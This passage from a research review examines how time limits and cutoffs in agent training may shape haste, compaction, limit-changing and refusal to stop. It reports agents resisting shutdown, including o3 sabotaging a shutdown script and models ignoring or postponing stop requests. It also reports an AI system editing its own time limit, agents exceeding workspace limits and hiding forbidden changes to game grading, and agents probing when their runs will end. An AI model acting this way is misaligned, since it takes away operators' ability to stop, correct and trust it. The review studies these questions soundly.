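| Training run | Tests per attempt, first pass | Tests per attempt, second pass | Change |
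|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 2.87 | 1.58 | −45% |
| With written advice on each repair | 3.16 | 1.78 | −44% |
| With written advice and extra tools and reminders | 2.83 | 1.21 | −57% |

Attempts in the ordinary run averaged close to the turn limit, so the agent may have run fewer tests to save turns. But tests took up only a small part of the budget. If each test used one turn, the fall from 2.87 to 1.58 tests per attempt saved slightly more than one turn. The indirect saving may have been larger, because a failed test usually leads to several more turns of debugging.

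Tang and colleagues warn that these counts come from one training run of each kind and do not establish why testing declined. The agent may have needed fewer tests as its fixes improved, or testing may have made too little difference to the reward for training to maintain it. An explicit penalty for long attempts can't be the reason, because the reward was 1 for a passing fix and 0 for anything else. The project also excluded cut-off attempts from updates, so any effect of the limit probably came from training on the attempts that fitted within it.

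A later change to the harness suggests that some of the missing tests mattered. The AI model that was improving the harness changed the tool for preparing a fix so that it ran related tests automatically. The pass rate rose by 6.3% relative to the previous version. However, the change also added new feedback messages, and the comparison used only 184 attempts for each version, so it can't show how much the tests contributed.

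Budget reminders may also have discouraged testing. In the run with the steepest decline, the agent received the low-budget reminders mentioned earlier to narrow its investigation, but it also received reminders to check its work. The model that designed the harness later reworded the budget reminder to clarify that focused tests were still worthwhile but repeatedly running every test was not. That version raised the pass rate by 3.5%, again in a small comparison.

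An agent's attempts can get shorter without the agent becoming more efficient. In the run with hints that spelled out the edit, attempts used 41% fewer tokens than in ordinary training, and the agent succeeded more often. But without the hints, the trained agent solved an average of 32.7% of problems on three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% after ordinary training, apparently because it had too little practice at finding the faulty code itself.

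### How well agents judge their own time

To plan around a limit, an agent needs to know how much of its budget remains and how much the rest of the work will use. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents know this about time. The study took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, removed the benchmarks' time limits and asked agents to work for a specified period. Each task had three requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. In separate runs, agents forecast how long a task would take and then worked on it with no requested duration.

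| Model | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error in following the request | Increase in working time when the request grew 16-fold | Typical error in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold | 2.9-fold |

Astra followed requests closely, while Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, usually running over the shortest request and stopping well before the longest. These differences came mainly from the models rather than the harnesses. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's on a smaller set of tasks, Astra still followed the requests much more closely.

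Fable 5.1's working time depended little on the time requested, which seems to conflict with Fable 5.2's steady pacing on OWE-Bench. The type of task may explain part of the difference. Fable 5.1 adjusted its time much more on open-ended work, where a solution can always be improved. On one optimisation problem it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150. All of OWE-Bench's tasks are open-ended. The results may also differ because OWE-Bench set deadlines rather than asking the model to fill the whole period, and because Fable 5.2 is newer.

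Forecasting was a separate skill, and Astra was no better at it than Fable. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but their median working times ranged from 6 minutes for Sol to 13 for Fable. Between 63% and 83% of their forecasts were too high. Such overestimates could make an agent rush even if it plans sensibly. With five minutes left, an agent will skip a three-minute final test if it expects the test to take ten. Underestimating the remaining budget, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its context window, would have a similar effect. Either error could cause haste in an agent that hasn't learned that cutoffs are bad, but nobody has tested how much of the observed haste comes from such misjudgements.

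Agents can work out elapsed time from timestamps and other clues. When asked afterwards how long a task had taken, Sol was typically off by 7% if it could use the ordinary record of its work. When researchers removed these clues, it was typically off by more than a factor of five. An agent that gets no information about time during training may likewise be unable to tell how close it is to a time limit.

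An agent can use all the requested time without working throughout. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent put itself to sleep in 14 after it appeared to have finished, and in another 74 it was rechecking earlier work near the end. On nearly two-thirds of the tasks, the shortest and longest time requests led to the same score, so stopping early often didn't lower the score. But on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

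### Telling the agent what remains

Some developers tell the agent how many steps it has left, as Song and colleagues do through a message in their SWE-Master harness. This may have helped their trained agent use most of its budget and still submit in time, though the half reward for unsubmitted work could also explain that.

A counter alone may have little effect on how agents behave. Ramp Labs, part of the financial software company Ramp, showed coding agents a running total of their spending and saw no change in behaviour. Tying success more closely to token use made no visible difference either. The agents also had a tool for requesting a larger budget, which they never used in more than 5,000 turns. Ramp Labs suggests that models have had no training that rewards them for saving resources, so the running total doesn't affect what they do.

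Some agents appear to look for information about when their runs will end, even when nobody provides it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation of agents that apparently came from internal runs at OpenAI. According to the investigation, these agents used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end, and shared information across runs on public wikis. Knowing when a run will end is useful for ordinary planning, but it would also help an agent trying to avoid the end.

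The most direct attempt to teach budget awareness is by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to solve problems within a stated number of seconds, with a timer that it could consult. It first learned from about a million worked solutions that a stronger model had produced under time limits, along with examples of games and data analysis. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

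- 0 if the answer came after the limit
- a small fixed reward, r_f, if the answer was on time but wrong
- r_f + r + λU if it was on time and correct, where r is the reward for accuracy, U measures how much of the time the model used, and λ sets the size of this bonus

The time bonus follows a sine curve, U = sin(π/2 × t/T), where t is the time taken and T is the limit. A model that uses half of its time gets 71% of the bonus, and one that uses 90% gets 99%. The last tenth therefore adds only about 1% of the bonus, while overrunning loses the entire reward. This encourages the model to use most of its time but leave a small margin.

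The next table shows how often different versions of the model finished on time when they had only 75% of the time normally needed. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of generally easier mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
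| Imitation of timed solutions | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary GRPO without a time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the clock | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

A model trained by reinforcement learning with a deadline finished on time more often than one trained with ordinary GRPO. It also reasoned for longer when it had more time, so it had learned to pace itself and not just to be brief. The original Qwen models hardly adjusted their reasoning to the time available.

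But most of the gain in the on-time rate came from imitation. On AIME, imitation added 16.7 percentage points and the timed reinforcement learning added another 6.6, which is about two problems if the test had the usual 30. On MATH, reinforcement learning didn't raise the rate.

Training under a deadline can also teach a model to answer in time without making it able to solve hard problems in that time. On AIME under this tight limit, the fully trained model finished 23 percentage points more of its answers than the original model did, but got only about 7 points more right. On MATH, it finished 8 points more and got 10 points more right.

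### Where the haste could come from

Cutoffs in training are one possible source of these habits. As derived earlier, zero scoring, partial masking and discounted forced submission can all favour finishing, and an agent can finish more often by working faster or stopping sooner. Ma and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since a deadline in training went together with better pacing. But their reward also included a bonus for using the time, and the model could see a clock and was instructed to treat time as its "most critical resource". Most repair agents face limits without all three of these features.

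Published training runs don't show a steady trend towards shorter attempts. Geng and colleagues' agent came to take fewer turns with partial masking but more without it, although in theory the unmasked run pushed it harder to finish. The unmasked agent did write less in each turn, which is one form of hurrying. Attempts also grew longer in Song and colleagues' training and in Singularity-Bench. A cutoff can also reward extra work if that work makes success more likely and fits within the limit.

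Length penalties are another possible explanation. Some developers subtract reward for long answers to save computing time, which would encourage a model to stop early whether or not it faced a cutoff. This could explain an agent that always does as little as possible, but it is a poor explanation for Opus, which worked more than three times as long on the aircraft when its limit doubled from eight hours to sixteen. If developers adjusted the penalty to the stated limit, it could produce this behaviour, but that would be closer to training with a deadline.

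Models may also have learned about deadlines by imitation. Human writing contains many examples of people rushing, leaving a margin or cutting a task short because time is running out. Developers also train models on recorded attempts by other agents, often keeping only the successful ones, which leaves out agents that ran out of time. As noted earlier, examples shaped by a limit can teach a model to stay within it even without a penalty for exceeding it. The large effect of timed examples in Timely Machine makes this explanation plausible. Copying people can't explain everything, though, because people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, while the agents in AgentTime mostly overestimated.

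Instructions in the prompt also affect pace. In the OWE-Bench experiments, Opus changed its pace when the limit in its instructions changed, long before any cutoff could affect it. The experiments don't show why Opus responded to the instructions when GLM-5.3 did not. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that a model may learn to control its working time if its reinforcement learning emphasises instructions about duration. The model would then be learning to follow a user's request, and would not need to learn to avoid being cut off. Context anxiety is harder to explain this way, because Sonnet 4.5 acted on its own mistaken estimate of the space left in its context window.

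Without the companies' training records, nobody outside can tell why the OpenAI and Anthropic models differ in these habits. The differences could come from how each company treats cutoffs, since an agent trained with forced submission could safely work until the last second, while one trained with zero scoring would need to leave a margin. They could also come from different instructions, examples or speeds of generating text.

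None of these studies isolates cutoffs as the cause of haste. The experiment proposed earlier, which compares agents that differ only in how training treats cutoffs, could do this if researchers also varied the stated deadline, as Cole and colleagues did. If the agents trained with zero scoring stopped earlier, ran fewer useful tests or lost more points under a short deadline than the others, the treatment of cutoffs would be the likely reason.

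## Avoiding the cutoff: saving context, background work and changing the limit

Besides working faster, an agent can try to avoid the cutoff by using fewer steps or less context, by using an extension that the developers provide, such as compaction, or by extending a limit without permission. Only the last resembles disabling an off switch, but an outcome reward can reinforce any of these behaviours.

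### Economy within the limit

Much of what fills a repair agent's context window is code it didn't need to read. Song and colleagues gave agents a tool, like those in programmers' editors, that finds where a function is defined without a text search. After further training with the tool, their own agent used 23.7% fewer input tokens and 17.5% fewer turns. It solved 61.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems, compared with 61.4% before. Some of the saving may come from the extra training rather than the tool.

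Developers can also reward economy directly. Lian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGILE*, trained a repair agent that writes detailed reasoning, a short digest of it and then a command at every step. The harness later removes the older reasoning and keeps only the digests. The reward is

success × (1 + β × min(R, γ))

where success is 1 or 0, R is the share of the full record that the digests save, β sets the size of the bonus and γ caps it. A failed attempt earns no bonus, so the agent can't trade a correct fix for a shorter record. The cap matters because the agent could otherwise increase R by padding its reasoning before the harness removes it.

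Running commands in the background saves time instead of context. When Cole and colleagues ran OWE-Bench with an eighth of the full time limit, 31% of Astra's commands and 37% of Sol's started a background job, compared with 16% of Fable's and 13% of Opus's. Across the shorter limits, the median run of the two OpenAI models spent 93 to 99% of its time generating replies. The Claude models spent 32 to 73%, because they waited longer for commands to finish.

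Running a command in the background doesn't pause the time limit on the whole attempt, but it can avoid a time limit on single commands if the harness times only the commands that the agent waits for. This is harmless if the limit exists to prevent a stuck command from blocking the agent. If the limit exists to save computing power, a long background job defeats its purpose even though the agent breaks no explicit rule.

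An agent can also delegate part of its work to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns only a short result. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes two related designs. In Context-Folding, the agent branches off to do a subtask, then replaces the steps it took there with a summary. In Recursive Language Models, a long input stays outside the context window, and the model inspects it with code and calls itself to answer questions about it. These designs save space in the main conversation but may increase total computation.

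### How compaction works

Compaction is the most common extension that developers provide. In the scheme that Song and colleagues built for repair agents, the harness keeps recent turns word for word and summarises older ones in blocks. Suppose it always keeps at least 5 recent turns and summarises 10 at a time:

1. For the first 14 turns, the model sees the whole conversation.
2. After turn 15, a model summarises turns 1 to 10. The harness replaces those turns with the summary and keeps turns 11 to 15 in full.
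3. After turn 25, a second summary replaces turns 11 to 20, and the process continues in the same way.

After 37 turns, the model would see the task, three summaries and turns 31 to 37. In general, with blocks of m turns and at least k recent turns kept in full, the number of summaries after t turns is (t − k)/m, rounded down. The conversation still grows by one summary per block, so compaction delays a full context window but doesn't rule it out.

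Song and colleagues tested the scheme on SWE-bench Verified with two existing models, each writing its own summaries.

| Average per attempt | MiniMax-M2.1, full history | MiniMax-M2.1, summaries | GLM-4.7, full history | GLM-4.7, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2.8M | 1.6M | 3.5M | 2.3M |
| Largest context, in tokens | 55,400 | 28,500 | 63,300 | 32,500 |
| Turns | 82.0 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 120.0 |
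| Problems solved | 68.4% | 69.8% | 66.2% | 65.8% |

The input runs to millions of tokens because the model rereads the conversation at every turn. Summaries cut this input by 42% for MiniMax-M2.1 and 36% for GLM-4.7. They had little effect on success. MiniMax-M2.1 solved about seven more problems with them, and GLM-4.7 solved two fewer.

The average attempt fell far short of filling the 128K-token window that the project normally uses for testing, so the summaries probably did more to save computing than to prevent cutoffs. They may even have made agents more likely to reach the turn limit, because GLM-4.7 used about 23 more turns per attempt, which brought it closer to the project's usual limit of 150. Song and colleagues suggest that the freed space let agents explore further and make more corrections. The agents may also have repeated work that the summaries left out.

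A simpler method is to delete old tool results without summarising them. Song and colleagues argue that this suits web search but harms coding, because the agent has to reread files or guess what they contained. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that deletes old results and an external memory, a set of files where the agent can save notes to consult later. In an internal test on search tasks, removing old results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory raised the gain to 39%. These figures are consistent with Song and colleagues' argument, since the tasks involved search.

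Developers can also let an agent resume after an interruption. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build climate models, gives each run six hours of working time. The clock pauses during recognised service failures, for up to six hours in total. In the last phase, the harness also resumes the session whenever the agent ends its turn, so stopping early doesn't normally end the run.

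### How reward reaches the text before a summary

When Song and colleagues added summaries to their own trained agent, it became neither more efficient nor more successful. They suggest that their 32-billion-parameter model was too small to use the summaries well. *ACM* (2026) gives some support to this view, reporting that the benefits of context management become measurable only once a model can sustain long attempts. Another possible explanation is that the agent had learned to work with its full history.

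Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to work with summaries, but the software must first divide the reward among the segments of an attempt. Compaction creates these segments, each starting from a shortened conversation. Only the last one contains the final answer or patch, so the earlier ones have no reward of their own.

*ReSum* (2025) calculates one advantage for a search agent's whole attempt and applies it to every segment, so all the text in a successful attempt would get the +0.71 from the earlier example. A useful search can therefore receive credit for a correct answer that comes two summaries later.

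ReSum uses a separate model to write the summaries. The company Cursor instead trains its coding model, Composer, to summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, as Cassano and Rush describe in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. Composer can then learn from attempts that are much longer than its context window and would otherwise have been cut off.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) also trains one model to do the task and write the summaries. The harness prompts the model for a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens of context remain. The agent then continues with the summary and, normally, its last two turns. This can happen up to three times per attempt.

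Li and colleagues use a learned value function to calculate an advantage for each token. If the software treated every segment as a separate attempt, it would place the final reward at the end of each one, as if the first summary had led directly to the result. They therefore multiply the advantages in a segment by (γλ)^N, where N is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how quickly credit fades with distance. If γλ were 0.99995 and 20,000 tokens followed, the multiplier would be about 0.37. Early text would still get credit for the result, but less than text written near the end.

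The next table shows the share of problems solved in a random sample of 200 from SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7-Flash had a 64K context window and GLM-4.5-Air an 80K window.

| Reinforcement learning | Compaction in the test | GLM-4.7-Flash | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 47.3% | 57.8% |
| None | Yes | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Without compaction | No | 52.5% | 58.3% |
| Without compaction | Yes | 48.2% | 62.5% |
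| With compaction, but no training on the summaries | Yes | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| With compaction and training on the summaries | Yes | 56.0% | 66.4% |

GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air both did best when they trained with compaction and learned to write the summaries. After training without compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash did worse when tested with it than without it, which fits the idea that Song and colleagues' agent lacked practice with summaries. But GLM-4.5-Air improved in the same situation, so an agent can sometimes benefit from compaction without practice. The quality of the summaries also matters. When GLM-4.7-Flash did the repairs and different models wrote the summaries, its success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

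The final reward is a noisy guide to which summaries were good, because the agent may make a careless edit after a good summary. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct measure. As the agent continues working after a summary, the software calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once given the summary and once given the original conversation. The difference between the two sets of probabilities, added up over the text that follows, is the distortion D, and the summary receives an extra reward of −D. A second training signal applies to the text after the summary and favours tokens that would have been more likely given the original conversation.

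A 4-billion-parameter model with a 32K context window solved 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with this method, compared with 46.8% when trained on the final reward alone. On a web research benchmark, the scores were 62.8% and 58.2%, with more variation between test runs. The reward for summaries did little by itself, and the large gain in software repair appeared only when Jiang and colleagues combined the two signals. The results make it less likely that size alone explains why Song and colleagues' much larger model didn't benefit from summaries, although the small model is from a newer generation.

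### Whether a full context window still interrupts the agent

In the earlier algebra, the agent's incentive to prevent a stop grew with V, the reward it could expect if it continued. Here, V is the expected reward from continuing with the full history, and V_s is the expected reward from continuing after a summary. If cut-off attempts get a reward of 0, an agent without compaction loses V when its context window fills, while an agent with compaction loses only V − V_s. If the agent would succeed 60% of the time with its full history and 50% after a summary, compaction reduces the loss from 0.6 to 0.1.

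Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent relying on compaction can lose little performance. Before reinforcement learning, their model solved 49.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a 128K window and no compaction, and 45.8% with compaction in a 32K window. The loss was probably larger than this 4-point average on attempts that needed a summary, since some attempts needed none. Even so, compaction lets an agent continue after its context window fills, with some loss of memory, so the interruption is closer to a pause than to a shutdown.

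An outcome reward can still teach an agent to avoid compaction, because attempts that keep their full history will succeed more often if summaries lose useful details. The extra reward in RECAP doesn't directly add to this pressure, since it applies only to the summary and the text that follows it. Its aim resembles the one Orseau and Armstrong set for safely interruptible agents, which is that the agent should act as it would have without the disruption. But RECAP trains the agent to continue well after a summary, which doesn't show whether it will accept being stopped for good.

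Most of these systems still have a final cutoff. Li and colleagues' three compactions give an agent with an 80K window about 320,000 tokens in total. *ECHO* (2026), which trains search agents to choose which earlier turns to keep, allows five rebuilds of a 32K context, or up to 192,000 tokens in total. If an agent uses up this larger budget, developers again have to decide how to score the attempt.

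Li and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether compaction reduces the pressure to hurry. GLM-4.5-Air wrote less and less reasoning per turn when it was trained without compaction, but more when it was trained with compaction and on the summaries. We would expect this if the cutoff had pushed the agent to save space. But its reasoning also became shorter when it was trained with compaction but not on the summaries, so removing the cutoff can't be the whole explanation.

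Compaction brings a different risk, because a summary can omit a rule the agent is supposed to follow. Jiang and colleagues keep the task instructions word for word, but in Li and colleagues' scheme the user's request is apparently kept only in the summary. The final reward doesn't directly train the model to keep a restriction that the tests don't check, such as a request to leave a certain file alone. An agent could therefore break a restriction because it no longer has any record of it.

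### Changing a limit without permission

The best-known case of an agent trying to change its own time limit dates from August 2024. It involved The AI Scientist, a Sakana AI system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. The company reported that the system unexpectedly modified and launched its own execution script. According to the company's account, which Slashdot reproduced, when some experiments reached the time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in its code instead of making the experiments faster.

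The system's job included editing experiment code. In the version that Sakana AI released, a separate program enforces the time limit, and the edit that the company published appears to concern timing code in the experiment itself, so it may not have affected the enforced limit. The system was also doing research at the time, not being trained under that limit, so the model may only have been imitating programmers who extend timeouts.

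The audit of OWE-Bench is larger and more recent. Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 runs by the fourteen models in the benchmark's main results, and checked each counted finding by hand. They found attempts to exploit the task or its grading in 38 runs (1.3%), including searching for hidden answers, concealing forbidden changes and writing code that worked only on the public examples. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, with 11 of 208 runs. No attempt to tamper with the grading raised a score.

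None of the attempts that Cole and colleagues describe changed a time limit. In the closest cases, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 each stored temporary data outside the task's allowed workspace, which exceeded a limit on memory rather than time. But the audit is a weak test of whether agents will extend their time, because only about 7% of the audited runs ended at the time limit, so few agents would have gained from moving it. It also covered only runs with the full time allowance, not the much shorter ones in which the harness often stopped the OpenAI models.

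Some agents don't use all the time they have. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two research projects in which the agents could check their remaining time, tokens and computing budget at any moment. In both projects, the agents spent less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. This is evidence against a general tendency to keep running for as long as possible, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if a limit were about to cut off unfinished work.

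To show that training causes agents to change limits, researchers would need to measure how often agents do this before and after training. Suppose the true rate rose from 1 in 1,000 attempts to 1 in 100. With 1,000 attempts at each stage, researchers would expect about 1 case before training and 10 after, which would usually be enough to detect the change. A single case in 100 attempts would be much weaker evidence, because at least one would occur about 10% of the time even at the lower rate.

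If agents edit the limit more often after training, that might be because training made them more willing to edit settings of any kind. To check, researchers could train a second group in sandboxes where agents can make the same edit but it doesn't change the enforced limit. If only the agents that gained time from the edit learned to make it, the extra time would be the likely reason. Researchers could then compare scoring cut-off attempts as zero with excluding them from training entirely, to see how much the treatment of those attempts contributed. The instructions would have to state clearly that the agent must not change the limit, because otherwise an agent might reasonably treat the edit as part of its job.

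## Requests to stop mid-task, and whether cutoffs explain refusals

An agent that keeps working after an operator tells it to stop is disobeying a person, which is different from changing a setting without permission, as an agent does when it edits its own time limit. Several groups have measured how often agents refuse to stop, but none varied how training treated cutoffs. Their results can therefore show only whether refusals follow the pattern we would expect if cutoffs caused them.

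### Stop requests in recorded work

The broadest of these tests is ShutdownMod, mentioned earlier for the model that responded to a stop order by hurrying. Biyani and colleagues take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a chosen point, add a stop request and ask a model to write the next reply. The model can stop, postpone the stop, reject it, or first ask the harness to check the request's digital signature. Instructions in the conversation identify the operator whose signature counts. Postponing, rejecting and carrying on with the task are all scored as non-compliance. The harness blocks task commands, so the test records only what the agent tries to do next.

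The recordings came from SWE-bench Verified, from a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work. Seven models were each tested on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not comply.

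| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Even when the non-compliance rate was low, some of the other replies weren't stops. On Terminal-Bench, 6.0% of replies contained neither a valid decision nor any work on the task. DeepSeek's model had a non-compliance rate of 8.5% there but registered a stop in only 71.5% of its tests.

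The scoring can also make agents look more defiant than they were. On SWE-chat, the plain request "Stop now, please" had the highest non-compliance rate, at 2.7%. But in 46% of the cases with a classified reason, the agent had agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant agents simply issued their next command.

Agents sometimes didn't comply even when they knew a request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the harness had confirmed the signature. Still, agents that checked were much more likely to comply. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance rate was 1.8% after a successful check and 28.7% otherwise. The agents chose whether to check, so this comparison can't show that checking made them more willing to stop.

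Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models rated how much each conversation resembled an evaluation, from 0 to 1. The benchmark conversations averaged 0.95 and 0.98, and the SWE-chat ones 0.79, about the same as real-use conversations from a separate collection. Non-compliance on SWE-chat fell between the rates on the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that recognising a test greatly reduced non-compliance.

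### A budget warning and a manager's order

One of the six requests, an order to stop because 95% of the token budget is gone, closely resembles a training cutoff. If agents had learned from cutoffs to hurry to finish as a limit approaches, they should resist this request more than the others.

It did so in a separate set of runs with no way to verify the sender. Biyani and colleagues removed the trusted operator, the signature check and a reminder that had described each request as a signed directive. The next table compares the percentage of non-compliance in these runs and in the main experiment.

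| Request | SWE-bench, unsigned | Terminal-Bench, unsigned | SWE-bench, signed | Terminal-Bench, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-budget warning | 20.6 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 6.3 | 22.5 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Direct stop | 6.0 | 23.7 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Task cancelled | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Production incident | 2.9 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Order from a human overseer | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

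Agents failed to comply with unsigned budget warnings more than twenty times as often as with the overseer's order on SWE-bench, and ten times as often on Terminal-Bench. But the two requests differ in more than the mention of a budget. The overseer's order names a person with authority and calls the halt an emergency. The budget warning is unsigned and implies that 5% of the budget remains, so an agent could take it as an automatic notice with room for one last step. Agents also failed to comply with the budget warning more often than with the direct stop request on Terminal-Bench, but that difference is small enough to be partly chance.

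Compliance varied widely between models. On SWE-bench, Kimi, DeepSeek and Gemini failed to comply with 38% to 46% of the unsigned budget warnings, while Grok and Sol complied with every one. Fable 5 ignored or resisted 1 of 50 warnings on SWE-bench and 35 of 50 on Terminal-Bench. A general habit of racing against limits would not easily explain such a gap within one model. The placement of the warning may have mattered more. It replaced the output of the agent's last command on SWE-bench but came after that output on Terminal-Bench, where an agent could mistake it for program output.

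Adding the signature protocol reduced non-compliance with the budget warning from 20.6% to 1.5% on SWE-bench. The protocol didn't change what the agent would lose by stopping, since its work would remain unfinished either way. If the agents had learned an aversion to running out of budget, a clearly labelled order overrode it in most cases. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the signature check, though, because the instructions and the reminder changed at the same time.

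### The reasons agents gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the explanations in non-compliant replies from the main experiment. The table gives the percentage in each category.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
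| Agrees to stop but chooses to postpone | 1.8 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| None given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

Of the reasons for not complying, treating the order as a deadline most directly suggests a habit learned from cutoffs, but it was rare. The percentages work out to about 15 of the nearly 1,200 replies that did not comply, and all 15 were responses to the budget warning. One of these was Kimi's statement that it needed "to quickly apply the fix."

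These figures probably understate how often agents hurried. More than half of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench gave no reason, and an agent can speed up without mentioning it. The stated reasons also come from the runs with signatures, where the budget warning had lost most of its effect. No comparable breakdown exists for the unsigned runs, although 77% of their non-compliant replies neither stopped nor registered a refusal. Even a clearly stated reason may not have caused the behaviour.

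Wanting to complete the work was a much more common explanation. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Under an outcome reward, an agent has the most to lose by stopping at this point, since one more command might earn the reward. A sensible employee might also ask for another minute here.

If the value of unfinished work drove the refusals, they should become more common as an agent gets closer to success. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and ended at 1.9%, largely because Qwen often suspected early requests of being fake and seldom suspected late ones. On SWE-chat, it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% throughout. Without signatures, the rate was higher in the last tenth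 than in the first on both benchmarks, at 10.0% versus 2.3% on SWE-bench and 22.9% versus 14.8% on Terminal-Bench. Position is only a rough measure of progress, because an agent near the end of a long recording may still be far from a working fix.

### When obeying is the mistake

An agent reads a lot of text that its operator didn't write, including web pages, files and program output. Attackers can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection, so developers have good reason to train agents to distrust instructions they find there.

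Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting the overseer's order to stop inside data files, code and database results, where agents should have carried on working. Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 planted orders, Grok for 15, Sol for 12, Fable for one and Qwen for none. But without signatures, Qwen and Fable had two of the three highest rates of non-compliance with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. Some of what looks like resistance to shutdown may therefore come from the same caution that protects agents against forged orders.

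Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, takes nearly the opposite view of orders in program output. The paper proposes a standard message that a server could send to ask an agent to stop, and counts obeying it as success. In the main test, an agent checked a server's health by running a few harmless commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a halt notice, either at the end of the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation.

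GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 trials. When the notice to stop came in the output, they never mentioned it. When it came as a message, they acknowledged it in all 20 trials but still finished the health check, running about 2.5 more commands on average. Failing to see the notice can't explain those 20 cases. On the same task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even though the notice was in the output.

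These two OpenAI models date from 2024, before the company released its reasoning models, so they probably had far less training on long tasks with outcome rewards than current agents do. If so, an agent can develop a tendency to finish its task before stopping without having gone through thousands of cut-off attempts.

The same models complied much more often when asked to leave before starting the task. When a notice on connection asked automated agents to leave the server, GPT-4o left in 15 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. An agent that leaves at that point loses no completed work, so the difference could reflect a reluctance to abandon a task in progress. But the notices also differed in wording and position, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from having started the task.

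Munirathinam also tested having the harness stop the agent. A small program scanned each command's output for the halt notice and ended the agent's session when it found one. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials across six models, while asking the agents to stop worked in only 28 of 120, including all 20 with Gemini. The program works much like a turn limit, because the model has no chance to write another reply. It is useful wherever the operator controls the harness, though an agent that had moved its work outside the harness could continue.

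### A shutdown script that the agent can edit

In ShutdownMod, the agent can only respond to a stop. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the research group Palisade Research, describes a test in which the agent can also prevent one. Models worked on simple mathematics problems in a sandbox, running a command to get each problem. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down. The model could prevent this by changing the shutdown script, which was an ordinary file.

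OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of the first 100 trials. When the researchers then told models in advance to allow themselves to be shut down, three OpenAI models still sometimes prevented it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. With a clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented it in 47% of trials.

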